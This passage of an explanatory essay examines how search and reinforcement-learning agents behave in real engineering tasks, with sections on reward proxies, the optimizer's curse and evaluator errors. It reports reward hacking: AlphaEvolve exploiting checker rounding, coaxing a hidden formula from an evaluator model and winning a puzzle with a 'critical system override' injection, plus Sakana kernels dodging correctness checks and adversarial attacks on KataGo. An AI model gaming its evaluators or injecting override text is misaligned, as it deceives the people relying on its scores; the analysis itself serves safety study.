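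Design mistakes are harder to fix in hardware than in software. Software can sometimes work around a faulty part of a chip, but engineers can't move a wire after the chip is made. AlphaEvolve's new circuit for TPUs is therefore harder to change than its storage rules for the Spanner database, which engineers can replace. The circuit is also counterintuitive, according to Google DeepMind, so engineers probably can't rely on experience to judge whether it is right and depend more on automatic checks of its answers.

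Those checks cover only what somebody thought to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* points out that many details of a scientific experiment emerge only once it is under way. The experts who used AlphaEvolve discovered unwritten constraints by seeing solutions that broke them. A reviewer who works from the same list as the evaluator adds little, because the winning design has already done well on everything in it. It helps to measure something different, as Google's engineers did when they ranked AlphaChip's layouts by final measurements instead of its training score. Proofs have a similar weakness. Lean can confirm that AlphaProof has proved a statement, but a person has to check that it is the statement the mathematician meant.

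### Live choices that make a file, and a fixed rule that acts live

MuZero-RC, the video agent of Mandhane and colleagues, has features of both kinds of deployment. An early mistake changes how many bits remain for the rest of the video, which can lead to more mistakes, but its effects on the agent stop when the video ends. A program can measure the finished file before anyone watches it. If the picture is poor or the file is too big, the old controller can encode the original again.

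People can't inspect every video, but they can look for patterns in the failures. This is probably how YouTube's engineers came to add rules for slideshows.

The scheduling rule for Google's data centers is the reverse case, because AlphaEvolve found it offline and it now acts continuously. For each machine that could run a new job, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

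score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score gives the machine higher priority. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the score is about −10. The rule therefore steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the other stranded.

Each assignment changes the free capacity available for the next job, so in this respect the rule is an online-acting system. Google tested it on recorded workloads in a simulator and on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used, then introduced it across all its data centers. Measurements afterward matched the simulator's results. The rule is also fairly safe by design, because Borg first identifies the machines that can run a job and the rule only ranks them. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine that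 can't run it.

Google DeepMind (2025) also counts the rule's readable code as an advantage. Google had considered deep reinforcement learning for the same task, which would have produced a neural network. The network would also be a finished artifact, but nobody can tell from its weights how it will assign jobs, so approving it before it goes live is a much weaker check than approving a four-term formula.

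### Could a search return a dangerous design?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a design could be dangerous even if it contains no mistake, because it is so good at what somebody asked for. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his argument that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and that a program built only as a tool could therefore cause much the same problems as an agent.

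Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, uses a story to argue that handing over a design can still be dangerous. A user asks a very capable language model, which has no aims of its own, how to get a lot of paperclips. The model first suggests buying them online. When the user asks for better ideas, it writes a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for plans and carries them out. It returns this program because running it would be an effective way to get paperclips. If the user ran it, the program might improve itself and become an uncontrolled agent.

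In the story, the user reads the code and decides not to run it. Veedrac accepts that this would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. The reading group's notes explain that a search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips doesn't select for sounding harmless, whereas a search for the most persuasive message does. The agents described here are safer in this respect because their scores come from running a program or measuring a layout. Engineers would lose some of this protection if they rewarded an agent for getting its designs approved.

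A more basic reply is that a search can return a dangerous design only if its search space contains one and its model of the world is good enough to find it. One participant in the reading group describes a tool as something whose outputs lie in a narrow, well-understood and obviously safe space. AlphaTensor fits this description very well because it can return only lists of small numbers, and any list that passes the check is a way to multiply matrices. With more computing power it might find a shorter method, but it still could not produce a plan. Veedrac's argument is about systems that are extremely good at general tasks, so it hardly applies here.

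The protein search covered 10^17 possibilities, but the space was still narrow because all of them were arrangements of helices and loops. Proteins can be toxic, though, and the score had no term for their effects on the body, so the search could produce a toxic protein only by accident. That risk is a good reason for laboratory tests, but it isn't the danger Veedrac describes.

The risk is harder to dismiss with AlphaEvolve, because it can write almost any program and Gemini encodes a lot of knowledge about computers and the world. Its evaluator also has to run each candidate program to score it, before anyone has read the code. Klarna's engineers could not have read all of the thousands of programs that their project tried. Users of such a system need to isolate the computer that runs the tests, since reviewing the winning program can't undo anything that an earlier one did.

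## How far can the reward be trusted outside a game?

In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a program that earns the full reward has done exactly what people wanted. Outside games, a reward can be as conclusive as a mathematical proof or as loose as a guess about what viewers will notice. MuZero-RC and AlphaChip both learned from looser rewards, which researchers have compared with better measures of success.

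### Some rewards settle more than others

This table lists the main kinds of reward in rough order, starting with the most conclusive.

| How the program judges success | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An algebraic identity | AlphaTensor's board reaches zero | Anything outside the identity, such as rounding errors |
| Every relevant test input | AlphaDev's programs for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers | Anything except wrong output |
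| A sample of inputs | AlphaDev's VarInt routine, with 80 inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| A measurement | Running time on real processors | Differences on other processors |
| A simulated estimate | AlphaChip's score for a layout | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
| A formula in place of human judgment | PSNR for video | Whatever people notice and the formula ignores |

VarInt is the routine that decodes whole numbers in Protocol Buffers. These numbers can have up to 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values, and Mankowitz and colleagues chose 80 test inputs that covered common uses. Those inputs cover more than their number suggests. The format stores seven bits in each byte, so an encoded number is one to ten bytes long, and a short program probably treats most numbers of the same length alike. Passing the 80 tests doesn't prove that it does, so somebody has to read the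 program to confirm it.

A reward based on running time can be measured very precisely. AlphaDev's program for sorting up to three numbers took about 4% less time than the human benchmark, and the uncertainty in each timing was only about 0.2%. When Fawzi and colleagues timed AlphaTensor's algorithms, the results varied by less than 0.4 percentage points between runs. But such a reward applies only to the machines tested.

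Even a perfect check verifies only what people specified. The identity behind AlphaTensor's reward holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers. Strassen's recipe passes the same check and can still give a wrong answer. It calculates the top-right entry of the product as m₃ + m₅, where

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Suppose that a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000. The school method gives the correct entry, 1. But a computer that keeps seven significant digits rounds 1 − 100,000,000 to −100,000,000, so m₃ and m₅ cancel and Strassen's method gives 0.

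AlphaTensor's reward had no term for rounding errors. Fawzi and colleagues mention numerical stability, which is resistance to such errors, and energy use as possible goals for future versions. Engineers could add either to the reward, but they would first have to realize that it matters for their application.

### Three ways to measure a picture

MuZero-RC's reward used PSNR, which depends only on the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. If every pixel in a picture becomes 10 levels brighter, PSNR falls to about 28 dB, although a viewer might hardly notice. Random speckles with the same average squared error give the same PSNR but look much worse.

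Two other measures are meant to be closer to what people see. SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares small patches of the two pictures by average brightness, contrast, and pattern of light and dark. Slightly brightening the whole picture barely changes the score. VMAF, which Netflix introduced in 2016, combines several measurements of detail and motion using a model fitted to viewers' ratings.

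Mandhane and colleagues calculated how much smaller MuZero-RC's videos were than libvpx's at equal quality, using each measure in turn to define quality:

| Measure of quality | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 4.72% smaller | 6.28% smaller |
| SSIM | 3.68% smaller | 5.11% smaller |
| VMAF | 0.53% smaller | 1.88% smaller |

All six figures are savings, so raising PSNR also improved the pictures by other standards. But when quality is measured with VMAF instead of PSNR, the augmented agent's advantage shrinks by 70% and the basic agent's by almost 90%. The 6.28% figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects how well the agent did on the measure it trained on.

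VMAF is also a formula, and it is only as good as the ratings it is based on. It is useful here partly because nobody had trained the agent to raise it. Mandhane and colleagues suggest using VMAF as the reward in future work. This would probably increase the saving at equal VMAF, but VMAF would no longer be an independent check. The engineers would need another one, such as showing the videos to people.

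Kahn reports that YouTube's 4% saving in live use came with no noticeable loss of quality. He also describes a reward that combined several measures of quality and bitrate, so the production version may not have relied on PSNR alone.

### Why slideshows went wrong

The agent did very well on complicated videos that other methods compress badly, but it had trouble with simple slideshows. Chenjie Gu of DeepMind told Kahn that the agent often gave more bits to the transitions between slides, because they contained more movement, and too few to the slides themselves. Viewers look mainly at the slides.

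PSNR may have contributed to this mistake. In Mandhane and colleagues' formula, it appears to depend on the squared error averaged over the whole video, so a few very bad frames can outweigh many good ones. If a slide fills 150 frames with a mean squared error of 5, and a half-second transition fills 15 frames with an error of 200, the average error is about 22.7 and the PSNR is 34.6 dB. Halving the error in the transition would add 2.2 dB, while halving it in the slide would add only 0.5 dB, even though the slide is on screen ten times as long.

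Alternatively, the agent may have seen few slideshows in training and handled them badly even by its own score. In that case, more training on slideshows would help, but if the reward was wrong, it could make the pictures worse. There are no published PSNR figures for slideshows that would settle this.

YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hand-written rules for that type of video. The rules work whichever explanation is right, but they cover only a failure that people had already noticed. A recorded lecture that cuts between a speaker and slides might need its own rules.

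Average results would not have revealed the problem. If one video in a hundred were a slideshow and each slideshow used 20% more bits than it should, the average saving would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, which is about the standard error in the augmented agent's results.

### What AlphaChip's score leaves out

In their tests of AlphaChip, the San Diego researchers used the version of its score in Google's released code, with weights that Google engineers had suggested. They express it as a cost, so lower is better:

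cost = wirelength + 0.5 · congestion + 0.5 · density

Wirelength and congestion mean much the same here as in the *Nature* paper's score. Density measures how full the fullest 10% of grid cells are.

Engineers actually care about the finished chip's timing, power and area, and the score contains none of these directly.

AlphaChip's cost formula can reward mainly short wires or mainly low congestion and density, depending on the weights given to the last two. One AlphaChip layout for the Ariane processor had a wirelength term of 0.102, a congestion term of 0.973 and a density term of 0.518. With congestion and density each weighted at 0.5, the layout's cost is 0.848, and wirelength accounts for only 12% of that. With the weights of 0.01 in the *Nature* paper, wirelength would account for 87%.

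### Does a better score mean a better chip?

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used commercial software to finish 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in a 45-nanometer technology, all with costs below 0.9. They then compared the layouts' rankings by cost with their rankings by final measurements.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every possible pair of layouts:

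τ = (pairs where the rankings agree − pairs where they disagree) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings always agree, and 0 means they agree as often as they disagree. Fifteen layouts make 105 pairs. The layout with the lower cost had less routed wire in about 66 of them, which gives a τ of 0.257. It had less total lateness in about 55, hardly better than chance. The last row of this table comes from a later test by the same group on 30 layouts.

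| | Cell area | Routed wire | Power | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength term, 45 nm | −0.221 | 0.317 | −0.144 | 0.163 | 0.317 |
| Congestion term, 45 nm | −0.029 | 0.086 | −0.010 | 0.105 | −0.048 |
| Density term, 45 nm | 0.096 | 0.230 | 0.096 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| Whole cost, 45 nm | −0.010 | 0.257 | 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| Whole cost, 7 nm | 0.058 | 0.402 | 0.320 | 0.051 | 0.090 |

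Goldie and colleagues call the 2023 test flawed. They point out that the cost had a weak but positive correlation with every final measure except cell area, which they treat as a fixed limit and do not try to reduce. They also argue that useful training signals are often noisy, citing language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Finally, they cite AutoDMP, a placement program from Nvidia whose developers used similar cost terms and found that they correlated with final results.

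Their more specific objections are to the choice of layouts. All 15 were versions of one design in an old technology, for which the congestion and density weights probably needed adjusting. Cheng and colleagues also gave no reason for leaving out layouts with costs above 0.9, a limit that excludes most of the results in their main table.

The objection to the cutoff is only partly right. Restricting a test to similar layouts usually weakens a correlation, so the cost may be better at separating good layouts from terrible ones than these figures suggest. But AlphaChip chooses among good layouts near the end of training, so the correlation among those layouts also matters. The small sample is a bigger problem. With 15 layouts, two unrelated measures would quite often produce a τ of 0.2 or more in either direction, so the test could not distinguish a weak correlation from none.

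### Newer evidence on the chip score

The 7-nanometer test in the updated paper by Cheng and colleagues addresses some of these objections. It uses twice as many layouts and a newer technology, but it again covers only Ariane and has a cutoff, this time at 1.0. The correlations with routed wire and power are now large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but those with timing are still close to zero.

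The same paper contains some evidence more favorable to Google. It lists nine separate training runs of AlphaChip on the 7-nanometer Ariane. In 31 of the 36 pairs, the layout with the lower cost also had less total lateness, which gives a τ of 0.72. Nine layouts are a small sample, but the contrast with 0.09 suggests that how well cost predicts lateness depends heavily on which layouts one compares.

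The cost looks much less reliable when comparing layouts made by different methods. On the 45-nanometer version of the BlackParrot processor, simulated annealing had the lowest cost (0.878) but the most total lateness (3,013 nanoseconds). The human expert's layout had the highest cost (1.263) and the least lateness (322 nanoseconds).

Those two layouts had the same wirelength term. The human layout scored worse on the cost function only because it was denser and more congested. Yet the software routed all its wires without breaking any manufacturing rules, and the routed layout used less wire than the other one. Crowding does serious harm when the wires no longer fit, but the cost function penalizes it well before that point.

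Crowding may cause trouble sooner in newer technologies, but even on the 7-nanometer BlackParrot, the human layout had less lateness than the annealed one, although its cost was higher (1.186 versus 0.808).

Cheng and colleagues conclude that using this cost as a target is not a sound way to design chips. That is a little too strong, because their correlations come from a single small design, and the cost did help AlphaChip produce layouts good enough for Google to manufacture. The cost seems adequate for finding reasonable layouts but unreliable for choosing the best one, especially when timing matters. Engineers can reduce the risk of a poor choice by first running the full evaluation on several layouts with low values of this cost.

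### Could the world supply the reward?

Some researchers hope to avoid poor reward formulas by rewarding agents for results measured in the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience instead of human data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

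"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that rewards depend on what happens after an agent acts, rather than on a person's opinion of the action beforehand. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. This helps because an expert who judges ideas in advance may reject an unusual one that would have worked.

According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the era of experience from AlphaProof in 2024. But AlphaProof's success is weak evidence of how well an agent would learn to improve someone's health from a step counter. Lean can check whether AlphaProof's proofs are correct, but a step counter can't check whether a person is healthier, since people can take more steps without their health improving.

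The cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested learned from a real measurement, a building's energy use. On its own, that reward would have been highest with the cooling switched off. The agent was useful because it also had to obey dozens of rules written by people.

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct rewards as well. In their proposal, user feedback would change how an agent combines its measurements, so a badly chosen reward could improve over time. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post that broadly supports learning from real results, objects that an account based mainly on reward leaves out how much people learn from one another through language.

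The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more serious objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that are more like MuZero than like language models, but he strongly disagrees that anyone already knows how to make such agents follow instructions or care about human welfare.

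In the essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that these agents will often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, because programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. A language model can usually distinguish "help me get fit" from "make my step counter show a high number", but a reward function that counts steps cannot.

Byrnes's point does not rule out Silver and Sutton's plan, because feedback from users might correct that mistake, much as YouTube's engineers corrected the slideshow problem. But the plan depends on people noticing what is wrong and giving honest feedback. MuZero-RC could only set compression levels, so it had no way to stop anyone from noticing a blurry slide, whereas an agent that talks to its users could learn to influence the feedback that is supposed to correct it.

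## What does search do with errors in a simulator or scoring program?

Search tends to pick options that a simulator or scoring program overrates. The more options a search compares, the more the winner depends on lucky scoring errors. Usually this only makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but if a few scores are wildly wrong, a long search can return a worse result than a short one. A proxy such as PSNR has a different problem, because a program can calculate it perfectly and it still misses part of what viewers care about.

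### The optimizer's curse

Even if a scoring method is right on average, the best option's score is probably too high, because an error in its favor probably helped it rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose that every design in a set has a true worth of 0, and the scoring program adds a random error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best score will be about 1.5 among 10 designs, about 2.5 among 100, and about 3.2 among 1,000, and the winner's advantage over the other designs will be entirely due to error.

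Real designs differ in quality. If their true worth varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. In general, when worth and error are both normal and average zero, a design with score s has an expected worth of

s · σ²(worth) / (σ²(worth) + σ²(error))

where σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The best of 1,000 designs then scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. That is disappointing, but it is still better than the best of 100.

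A larger search is more likely to find a design whose score is wrong by a rare, large error. Suppose a bug adds 20 points to one design in 1,000, regardless of quality. A search of 10 designs has about a 1% chance of including such a design. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which then wins even if it is mediocre.

| Designs compared | Winning score, all equally good | Winning score, worth varies | Winner's true worth | Winner's true worth, with the bug |
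|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The result is even worse if the bug favors bad designs, as a missing safety check would. If each affected design is really worth −5, a search of 1,000 designs returns one worth about −2.3 on average, which is worse than picking one at random, worth about 0.

These figures assume the designs are independent. AlphaEvolve builds new programs from earlier ones that scored well, so once one program benefits from a bug, later ones can inherit the code that exploits it.

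The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment for three options at 0.85 when their true values are equal, 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of an error in its simulation.

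The usual remedy is to shrink every score toward the average, by half in the example above. Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and a similar paper did the same a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the later paper's authors. Shrinking makes the forecast less biased, but it changes which option wins only if some scores are less reliable than others. It also does little about a rare bug that nobody has allowed for.

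### Three places where errors can enter

An error in the simulator used for training affects everything the agent learns, and nothing in training reveals it. For example, Maggiolo and colleagues simulated hedging markets that never react to trades. A strategy of very large trades would look better in those markets than it is, and nobody would find out until they tested it on a real market.

MuZero's learned model is easier to correct, because training keeps comparing it with real results, but only for actions that the agent has taken.

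Errors in the evaluator, the program that scores the results, are the most direct problem. A candidate that triggers a bug there receives a reward for it. The search has no other information about what counts as success, so a person has to notice the mistake.

### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They used the learned model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, then compared the prediction with the reward in the real task.

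Short predictions were almost exact, but the error grew as the model predicted further ahead, up to ten steps in the pole and landing tasks and five in Breakout. This happened even for actions that the agent would normally choose, and the errors were larger for sequences it was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better strategies that the same agent learned later. A longer search can't find a better strategy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

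The researchers then tested how these errors affect planning. They gave every action the same prior probability, so that the policy no longer guided the search, and replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. This search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than the same search using the true rules.

With the policy's guidance restored, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. It didn't beat the policy in Breakout. The complete MuZero agent, which also has its value network, benefited from planning in all three tasks.

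These results suggest that the policy term in MuZero's selection rule also helps by keeping the search near familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that guided searches followed paths with smaller prediction errors.

All three tasks are simple and have no randomness, so the errors could be larger or smaller in an engineering problem. Still, the study supports the suggestion by Schrittwieser and colleagues that extra search helped so little in Atari because the model was inaccurate. More search may not make a MuZero-style agent more reliable in an unfamiliar situation. This problem could not arise directly in Mandhane and colleagues' tests of MuZero-RC, because they had switched the search off.

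The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues guarded more explicitly against the optimizer's curse. It rejected settings when its ten networks disagreed too much, so an overly favorable prediction from one network was not enough for a setting to be chosen.

### How KataGo loses to weak players

Go's rules and scoring are exact, so the simulator and scoring program contain no errors. A network can still misjudge positions it rarely saw in training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo. KataGo, which learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

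The adversary was a second program trained by AlphaZero's method, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary's tree search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. The adversary therefore learned to find KataGo's mistakes rather than to play well in general.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

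A second adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's computation, found a different weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which this attack was under way. That stopped the existing adversary, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports more attacks on later networks, including a network whose training included positions from newer adversaries.

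| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's search rounds per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Second adversary | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the rule | Second adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Second adversary | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | The same, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | A newer version | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | A still newer version | 65,536 | 56% |

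Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches for 4,096 rounds per move. More search made the attack less successful, but KataGo still lost most games with 10 million rounds per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. KataGo therefore misevaluates ring-shaped groups in general, not just in one sequence of moves.

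Retraining the adversary took more computation per percentage point of wins than the original attack had, so Wang and colleagues think that much more practice against such attacks might eventually make them require too much computation to be practical. That had not happened by mid-2024. This kind of gap may seldom matter for a video compressor, since nobody is designing videos to defeat it. It is more serious for an agent like ARTUµ, because a real enemy would have reason to look for its mistakes.

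### How AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators

AlphaEvolve searches over programs, which gives it many ways to exploit a scoring error. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Their coauthor Terence Tao writes that it was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their checking code (*math discovery at scale*, 2025).

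In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the checker couldn't distinguish their distances. The researchers changed the score to penalize very short sides. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex was the same distance from three others, but none with four.

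The researchers guarded against similar tricks in other problems:

| Problem | Possible exploit | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange seven equal, endless cylinders so that each touches all the others | Rounding errors when cylinders are nearly parallel | Count only contacts inside a fixed cube | An almost exact arrangement within two hours |
| Place points so that no k of them form a convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide or nearly lie on a line | Reject such arrangements | Matched the known record but did not beat it |
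| Find the largest flat shape, or "sofa", that fits around a corridor corner | Passing through a wall between two recorded positions | Count only the parts that provably stay inside throughout | Within 0.02% of the best possible area |

The sofa remedy is especially strong because its errors can only make a score too low, so choosing the best of thousands of candidates no longer favors overrated ones. With the same approach, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. Tao also recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of a rounded value.

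Evaluators that contain language models were harder to fix. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the formula. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to include the formula in its answer, and the best programs got it to do so as fast as possible. The researchers then limited the model's answers to "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but the model often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

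In another experiment, three cheap models played guards in a logic puzzle, some of whom had to lie. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won the top prize of $110 every time, but these earned only $83 on average because the models couldn't follow them. After many rewordings, AlphaEvolve reached $110 by opening the question with an announcement that a "critical system override" was in effect and telling the guard to speak only the truth. The evaluator gave this question a perfect score even though it broke the puzzle's rules, after scoring a correct solution poorly.

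Incomplete tests can mislead even when no program exploits a flaw in the scoring. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but when they tried one program on every size, its results on the other sizes were inconsistent. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, also warns that an apparently perfect score may come from weak tests or a scoring defect.

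### Sakana AI's fast kernels

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics chips. Sakana reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and some speedups of 50 times or more.

According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels soon noticed that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code.

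*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a language model to write kernels, describes a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied Sakana's tasks. KernelBench first ran a reference program to get the correct answer, then ran the new kernel. The new kernel's output could be placed in the memory that still held the correct answer. When this happened, a kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass, and one that did nothing could seem both correct and extremely fast. The Kevin project fixed this by running the new kernel first.

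That fix closes only one loophole. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists others, such as code that calls an existing library instead of a new kernel, or code that includes a new kernel but never uses it.

Sakana's Lange, Sun and colleagues later measured how much such loopholes had inflated the results of a newer version of their system, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times, which are examples of the rare large errors that can dominate a search.

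A stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, checks each kernel with varied inputs and starting conditions and measures its speed in several ways. Language models screen kernels for errors before the real tests, but they can't replace those tests because they classified only 73–82% of kernels correctly on small test sets.

The new benchmark checked correctness on several input sizes, but the search still rewarded speed on only one. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on other sizes, while those for a more complex operation kept it. Lange and colleagues say that getting a speedup across all sizes remains difficult.

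Later projects have added other defenses. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the raw speedup with a normalized reward, which probably makes a false 100-fold speedup less attractive. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviews the fastest apparently correct kernel for each task and, if it seems to cheat, moves on to the next fastest. This order makes sense because selection concentrates errors among the fastest kernels. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a formal requirement that kernels also work on input sizes left out of the tests, but acknowledges that this does not eliminate reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward without doing the intended task.

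## What does a new task change for safety, and what does it leave alone?

Giving a game-playing agent a real-world task leaves its learning rule and search almost unchanged, but it changes what the agent can affect and which of those effects raise its reward. Nearly the same program that once affected only a Go board can therefore affect millions of people.

MuZero-RC, the agent that sets compression levels for YouTube, is a convenient example because Mandhane and colleagues stayed close to the original MuZero's training setup.

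| Part | MuZero playing Go | MuZero-RC | How much it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Policy learns from visit counts, value from results | The same, with extra predictions about size and picture quality | Slightly |
| Search | Tree search in a learned model | The same in training, none in tests | Only in use |
| Network weights | Learned from Go | Learned from video, starting from scratch | Completely |
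| Observations | Stones and recent positions | Statistics about the clip and the frames encoded so far | Completely |
| Action space | 361 points, or pass | 256 compression levels | Completely |
| Reward | Win or loss | Better or worse than past attempts | Mostly |
| Time horizon | One game | One clip | Slightly |
| Connections to the world | None beyond the board | Video files that people watch | Completely |

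Compressing a clip is a smaller problem than playing Go. The agent has 256 possible actions per turn instead of 362, and a typical clip lasts 150 turns, while a game of Go can last 300. Someone who reviewed only the learning and search code would find little reason to treat the two agents differently.

Because the weights are new, tests of the Go player don't show which compression levels MuZero-RC will choose. They can still reveal tendencies that come from the search itself, such as favoring options that a scoring program overrates, and these can reappear in any task.

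The last row matters most for safety. In Go, the score takes the whole final position into account. Compressing a video affects whether people enjoy it, can read the text in it, and keep watching, but MuZero-RC's reward depends only on PSNR and bitrate. The move from Go to video compression therefore introduces effects that the reward ignores, and they come from the new connections rather than from any change in the algorithm.

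### What can an agent gain by controlling?

Some effects that a reward ignores are harmless accidents, while others would help the agent if the reward were slightly different. Causal influence diagrams can distinguish the two before training. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a situation as points joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its direct effect. The points represent the agent's decisions, its rewards (called utilities), and everything else that matters.

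An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on something if influencing that thing is a way to change its reward. Let U be the total reward and X anything else in the diagram. Let X(d) be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen the action d instead of its actual one. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which

E[U, with X replaced by X(d)] ≠ E[U]

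where E means the expected value. Only X and its consequences change in this comparison, and everything else still follows from the agent's actual choice. In a blog post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe it as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that works through X can change the reward, the agent has the incentive.

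*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a man who wants green grass and is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has an incentive to control the grass. He has no incentive to control the weather, even though it affects the grass, because his sprinkler can't change it. The paper points out that an earlier definition ignored this limit, so it gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

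Everitt and his coauthors proved a simple rule for finding these incentives. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a path

decision → … → X → … → reward

An agent can have an incentive to change X only if the diagram has a path from the agent's decision to X and another from X to the reward. Without the first path, the agent can't affect X, and without the second, changing X doesn't affect the reward. Even when both paths exist, they show only that an incentive is possible, because the effects along them may cancel or be too small to matter. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

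The rule covers a single decision, but MuZero-RC makes about 150 in a five-second clip. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, though the diagram then no longer shows which frame an incentive belongs to.

### Why no viewer affects MuZero-RC's reward

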